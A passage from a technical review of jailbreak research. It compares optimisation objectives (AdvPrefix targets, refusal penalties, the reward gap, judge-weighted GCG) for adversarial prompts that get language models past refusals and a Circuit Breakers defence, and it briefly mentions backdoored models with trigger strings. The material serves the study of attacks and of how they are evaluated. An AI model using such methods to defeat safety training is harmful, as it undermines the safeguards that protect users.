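| Llama-3 | 54% → 76% | 24% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1 | 52% → 82% | 32% → 55% |
| Gemma-2 | 96% → 83% | 12% → 51% |

All four models complied more often after the opening, but only two refused clearly less often. On Gemma-2, direct refusals became more common even though the overall success rate rose from 11% to 42%, so counting only refusals would have made the new targets look worse.

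AdvPrefix can also use several targets at once. It adds their probabilities before taking the logarithm, so a prompt scores well if the model is likely to produce any of them. A limerick search could accept both "Here's a limerick" and "Here is a short limerick". This should help if requiring one exact wording is a serious obstacle. Using several targets raised success from 45% to 60% on Llama-3.1 with shorter strings, but changed it by no more than about two points either way on the other three models, where one well-chosen wording was apparently enough.

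The same judge helped select the targets and graded the final answers, so AdvPrefix may have picked openings that this judge overrates. Zhu and colleagues checked this by regrading the whole-prompt runs with three other judges. On Llama-3, the gain was 65 points with their own judge, 54 with HarmBench's classifier, 44 with JailbreakBench's judge and 70 with StrongREJECT. On Llama-3.1, the gain ranged from 6 to 21 points, so the improvement there is much less certain.

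The targets also raised the success rate of a second search method, AutoDAN, from 5% to 78% on Llama-3 and by 9 to 16 points on the other three models. This AutoDAN writes a readable prompt one token at a time and is different from the genetic algorithm of the same name.

Geisler and colleagues generated AdvPrefix targets for Llama 3 8B and ran ordinary GCG with them on HarmBench requests. The success rate, measured with HarmBench's judge, rose from 35% to 70%. The requests, judge and research team all differed from those in the original study, so this is strong evidence that the usual target limited GCG's success on this model.

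Success rates don't measure how good the successful answers are. Zhu and colleagues therefore had another judge compare each answer with one from a model modified to stop refusing. The attacked model's answer won about 10% of the time with the usual target and between 30% and 50% of the time with the selected targets. Even so, the researchers report that none of the answers contained materially harmful information that people couldn't find on the internet.

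### Contrasting the target with a refusal

Zhou and colleagues keep the usual target but add a penalty to the loss for common refusal phrases anywhere in the early part of the answer, to make refusals less likely. They argue that refusals are easier to specify than compliant answers because refusals use a narrow set of phrases.

The penalty for a refusal token with probability p is −log(1 − p). If the limerick model has a 90% chance of writing "sorry", the penalty is 2.30. At 1% it is 0.01, and lowering the probability further barely reduces it. Zhou and colleagues chose this form because reversing the sign of the ordinary loss would give a score with no lower limit. A search could then neglect the target and keep improving the score by making "sorry" less likely, long after the model had stopped saying it.

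The penalty can discourage refusals that follow an agreeable opening, which the target loss doesn't measure. But it can't detect a joke, a change of subject or an answer that stops early. Zhu and colleagues found few direct refusals and many unfaithful answers on Gemma-2, so a penalty of this kind would probably have helped little there.

The reward gap, which Xie and colleagues propose, makes a more elaborate comparison. It needs a reference model, ideally the tested model before its safety training. The log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a text measures how much the training favours that text. Xie and colleagues call this log ratio the implicit reward. The reward gap is the implicit reward of a harmless reply minus that of the target:

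gap = log [P(harmless reply) / P_ref(harmless reply)] − log [P(target) / P_ref(target)]

where P is the tested model's probability after the prompt and P_ref is the reference model's. The harmless reply is one the tested model gives to the original request, typically a refusal. A large positive gap means that training still favours the harmless reply. A negative gap means that it favours the target, which Xie and colleagues describe as a misspecified reward.

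The table applies this to the two limerick prompts, using invented probabilities for the two models. As before, the scripted prompt, which specifies the model's opening words, produces a limerick 9% of the time, and the birthday prompt produces one 42% of the time.

| | Scripted prompt | Birthday prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Target, tested model | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Target, reference model | 0.95 | 0.04 |
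| Harmless reply, tested model | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Harmless reply, reference model | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Target loss | 0.105 | 3.00 |
| Reward gap | 3.97 | 0.47 |

The target loss ranks the scripted prompt first, but the reward gap ranks the birthday prompt first. This is because the reference model would also obey the script, so we can learn little about the tested model's refusals from the target's high probability. Training has made the harmless reply fifty times more likely after the scripted prompt and only twice as likely after the birthday prompt.

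However, Xie and colleagues' search minimises a modified version of this quantity. It multiplies the tested model's log-probabilities by a constant, which worked better in practice, and adds a penalty for unreadable text. In the limerick example, any constant above about 2.3 would put the scripted prompt first again, and theirs was much larger. The search score can therefore rank prompts differently from the reward gap used as a diagnostic.

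On Vicuna-13B, the gap was good at distinguishing prompts that worked from prompts that failed. When one prompt of each kind was picked at random, the one that worked had the lower gap 97% of the time and the lower target loss 82% of the time. Prompts with a negative gap almost always worked. However, the test favours the gap in two ways. It used refusal keywords to judge which prompts worked, and the gap includes the probability of a harmless reply that often contains such keywords. It also pooled prompts from a search on the gap with prompts from a search on the target loss. The first group probably had both lower gaps and more successes, so the gap could look accurate partly because it differs between the two groups.

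An earlier check used five models with planted backdoors, which are trigger strings that make a model behave harmfully. The gap was negative for about 20% of prompts without a trigger and nearly 99% with the right one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the harmful replies used to compute the gap came from the same models with the same triggers, so the triggers were bound to make those replies likely.

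The reward gap has mixed results as a search objective. The search follows the procedure of AdvPrompter, Paulus and colleagues' method for training a model to write attack strings, so the objective is nearly the only difference between the two. The table gives success rates on AdvBench's test set, first with AdvPrompter's loss and then with the reward gap.

| Tested model | At least one of ten attempts | Single attempt |
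|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 68% → 94% | 20% → 48% |
| Vicuna-7B | 88% → 98% | 33% → 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% → 100% | 54% → 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% → 40% | 8% → 17% |
| Llama-2-7B | 8% → 11% | 1% → 5% |

The gains are large on Vicuna-13B and, for single attempts, on Mistral-7B. On Llama-2, the rise from 8% to 11% is three more requests out of about 100. On the training requests for that model, success within ten attempts fell from 18% to 15%, although success with a single attempt rose from 8% to 13%. The baselines also vary. Xie and colleagues took most of them from the original AdvPrompter paper, but when they trained AdvPrompter on Vicuna-7B themselves, it succeeded on 74% of test requests instead of 88%.

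All these figures rely on refusal keywords, which suit an objective that suppresses refusals. The reward gap also did better on AdvBench when Llama Guard and GPT-4 judged the answers, so keywords can't explain the whole advantage. But neither judge checked whether the answers were complete and faithful. GPT-4's task was to decide whether the model had properly refused.

Without the reference model, the search simply raised the target's probability and lowered the harmless reply's. On Llama-2, this succeeded on none of the test requests, even with ten attempts each. Xie and colleagues think the reference model stops the search from giving too much weight to suppressing the harmless reply. For example, a prompt that changes the subject to gardening would make any model unlikely to say "I don't write limericks", but it wouldn't make the model more likely to write one. When a much smaller model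 served as the reference, success within ten attempts stayed at 11%, but success with a single attempt dropped from 5% to zero.

### Putting a judge in the loop

The most thorough change replaces the fixed text with answers that the tested model writes during the search. Geisler and colleagues call their version REINFORCE, after the reinforcement learning technique it uses. A judge scores each answer, and the search minimises

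loss(x) = −Σᵢ wᵢ log P(yᵢ | x)

where yᵢ is one of up to four texts and wᵢ depends on how its score compares with the others. The texts are the fixed affirmative opening, the model's greedy answer, one random answer and, if there is one, a harmful answer from earlier in the search. A text with a positive weight attracts the search, and one with a negative weight repels it.

Suppose the limerick model refuses in both its greedy and random answers but wrote a full limerick a few steps earlier. The judge scores the refusals 0 and the limerick 1, and the fixed opening, "Sure, here is", gets its minimum score of 0.5. The weights are then about −0.40 for each refusal, 0.85 for the limerick and 0.23 for the fixed opening. The search now mainly favors prompts that make the model's own limerick more likely, whatever words it starts with.

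Geisler and colleagues tested this objective with GCG and with projected gradient descent, which adjusts a continuous version of the prompt. The table shows success rates on 200 HarmBench requests, as scored by HarmBench's main judge.

| Model | GCG, target loss | GCG, judge-weighted | Projected gradient descent, target loss | Projected gradient descent, judge-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
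| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The new objective did better in all ten comparisons, but the size of the gain depended on the search method. On Llama 2 7B, it raised success by 24 points with GCG but only 5 with projected gradient descent, which performed poorly on that model under either objective. On Llama 3 8B, switching from GCG to projected gradient descent while keeping the target loss raised success from 35% to 57%. So the loss was not the only thing limiting GCG there, although projected gradient descent also had more tokens to adjust.

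According to the abstract, attack success against a Llama 3 8B defended with Circuit Breakers rose from 2% to 50%. Replacing only the objective raised it from 2% to 23% on the full set of requests. The 50% comes from a further experiment that replaced the fixed opening with a harmful answer the undefended model had given to the same request. That experiment could include only requests on which an attack on the undefended model had already worked. If those are the 73% of requests in the table, a 50% success rate on them is about 37% of all requests.

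The paper's appendix includes a comparable result without this restriction. When Geisler and colleagues used AdvPrefix targets as the fixed text, the judge-weighted search succeeded against the defended model on 48% of requests. The table compares the four combinations.

| Objective and fixed text | Llama 3 8B | With Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Target loss, usual target | 35% | 2% |
| Target loss, AdvPrefix target | 70% | 14% |
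| Judge-weighted, usual target | 73% | 23% |
| Judge-weighted, AdvPrefix target | 81% | 48% |

On the undefended model, choosing a better target did almost as well as adding a judge, and a difference of 3 points on 200 requests could easily be chance. Most of the benefit there seems to come from dropping "Sure, here is" as the target, which both changes do. Against the defended model, neither change achieved much alone. AdvPrefix had selected its targets for the undefended version, so they may have suited the defended one poorly. A judge-weighted search can abandon an unsuitable target once the model has produced a harmful answer of its own.

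The defended model's answers often stuttered towards the end. A judge may accept such an answer because of its beginning even if the rest is unusable, so these success rates may overstate how useful the answers were.

### Which part of the new objective matters?

Geisler and colleagues added the texts one at a time on Llama 3 8B to find out which mattered. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 35% of requests. Adding a random answer gave 36%, and extending the fixed opening to a full-length answer gave 34%. Storing the best harmful answer raised success to 56%, and including the greedy answer raised it to 73%.

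The first and last figures match the main results on 200 requests, but the three in between come from ablations on a sample of 50, so their margins of error are as large as 14 points. The two large changes are probably real, though their exact sizes also depend on the order in which the researchers added the texts. The other changes are too small to distinguish from sampling error.

Sampling and judging an answer at every step therefore brought no measurable benefit until the search could keep a harmful answer and use it as a target. This fits the AdvPrefix results, since a stored answer is also a target in the model's own words that has already led to compliance. The benefit from including the greedy answer also has a simpler explanation, which is that the researchers evaluate only that answer, so the search optimizes for exactly what they measure. Randomly sampled answers to the same prompt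 may not be harmful even when the greedy answer is.

GCG uses its objective both to propose token changes and to select among them. In a second ablation, Geisler and colleagues varied these two steps separately, combining three ways of proposing changes (at random, with the gradient of the target loss, or with the judge-weighted gradient) with two ways of selecting them (by target loss or by the judge-weighted score).

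Changing the objective mattered most when selecting among candidates. The ordinary target-loss gradient was good enough to propose them, as long as the judge-weighted score was used to select among them. Geisler and colleagues suggest that GCG tests so many varied candidates at each step that the proposals don't have to be very precise. Target loss thus seems adequate for suggesting which tokens to try, but weaker for deciding which prompt to keep.

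The judge-weighted gradient also seemed to help when target loss was used for selection. But some of that improvement may come from how the final prompt was chosen, because every run that used the new objective anywhere also used it to choose the final prompt from all the steps. Nurlanov and colleagues likewise got most of their gain by using a judge to choose among prompts that an ordinary search had already found.

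### What does the improvement cost?

The timed comparison gave ordinary GCG ten times its usual number of steps. A step of the judge-weighted version took 9.4 times as long on average, so the two methods had roughly equal computing time. With projected gradient descent, a step took 33 times as long as usual. This method makes only one change to the prompt for each set of answers, while GCG uses each set to compare hundreds of candidates.

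Selecting AdvPrefix targets for one request took Geisler and colleagues about five minutes on two graphics processors. At the speeds they report, an ordinary GCG search on Llama 3 8B takes about 11 minutes on one processor. Target selection therefore roughly doubles the total, to about 21 processor-minutes, assuming the new targets aren't much longer than the old ones. A judge-weighted search would take around 100 minutes at the average rate.

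On the undefended Llama 3 8B, the method that uses less compute reached 70% and the one that uses more reached 73%. A tester can also reuse the selected targets in later searches on the same model and requests. The extra compute is easier to justify for a defended model, where a fixed target did much worse.

Both methods need a judge and many full answers. AdvPrefix uses them before the search to estimate how often the model complies after each candidate opening. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a computational burden. The reward gap needs no judge during the search, but it needs a suitable reference model and the probabilities of two texts under both models.

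### Did the search exploit its judge?

The same HarmBench judge guided the GCG runs and graded their results. If the search exploited that judge's errors, the final grading would repeat them.

Geisler and colleagues compared the scores from the search with those from the final evaluation. For the GCG runs, they report that success carried over almost perfectly. The judge-weighted searches averaged 81% success on answers cut off at 128 tokens, the length used in the search, and 80% on answers of up to 512 tokens. This shows that the answers didn't deteriorate after the first 128 tokens. It doesn't show whether the judge was wrong about them, because the same judge scored both lengths.

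The runs with projected gradient descent are a better test, because a smaller HarmBench judge guided the search and the main judge graded the results. The two judges disagreed over short answers, which suggests that the search exploited some of the smaller judge's errors, but much of the disagreement disappeared on longer answers.

Averaged over the five models, the new objective added 16 points when a different judge did the grading and 25 points when the same judge did. With target loss, GCG and projected gradient descent had almost the same average, 55% and 54%. The extra 9 points could therefore come from exploiting the judge, but GCG may also work better with the new objective. The two HarmBench judges may share some errors, so even the 16 points could include a few false successes.

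False positives could account for the whole improvement if they made up enough of the judge-guided successes. Assuming all the successes under the ordinary objective were genuine, the false-positive share would have to be about 52% on Llama 3 8B, where GCG's success rate rose from 35% to 73%, but only about 9% on Vicuna, where it rose from 86% to 95%. On the defended Llama 3 8B, it would have to be more than 90%. Nasr and colleagues' later attack on Circuit Breakers makes that unlikely, since it succeeded on every request they tested and they checked the successes by hand.

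All the swaps described here used models from 2023 and 2024. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has since applied the judge-weighted version of GCG to newer models, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-1B, but its human labels cover only answers that another judge had already flagged, so they don't show how much of the reported gain is real. To find out, researchers would have to run both searches on the same requests and have people label a random sample of all the answers without knowing which search produced them.
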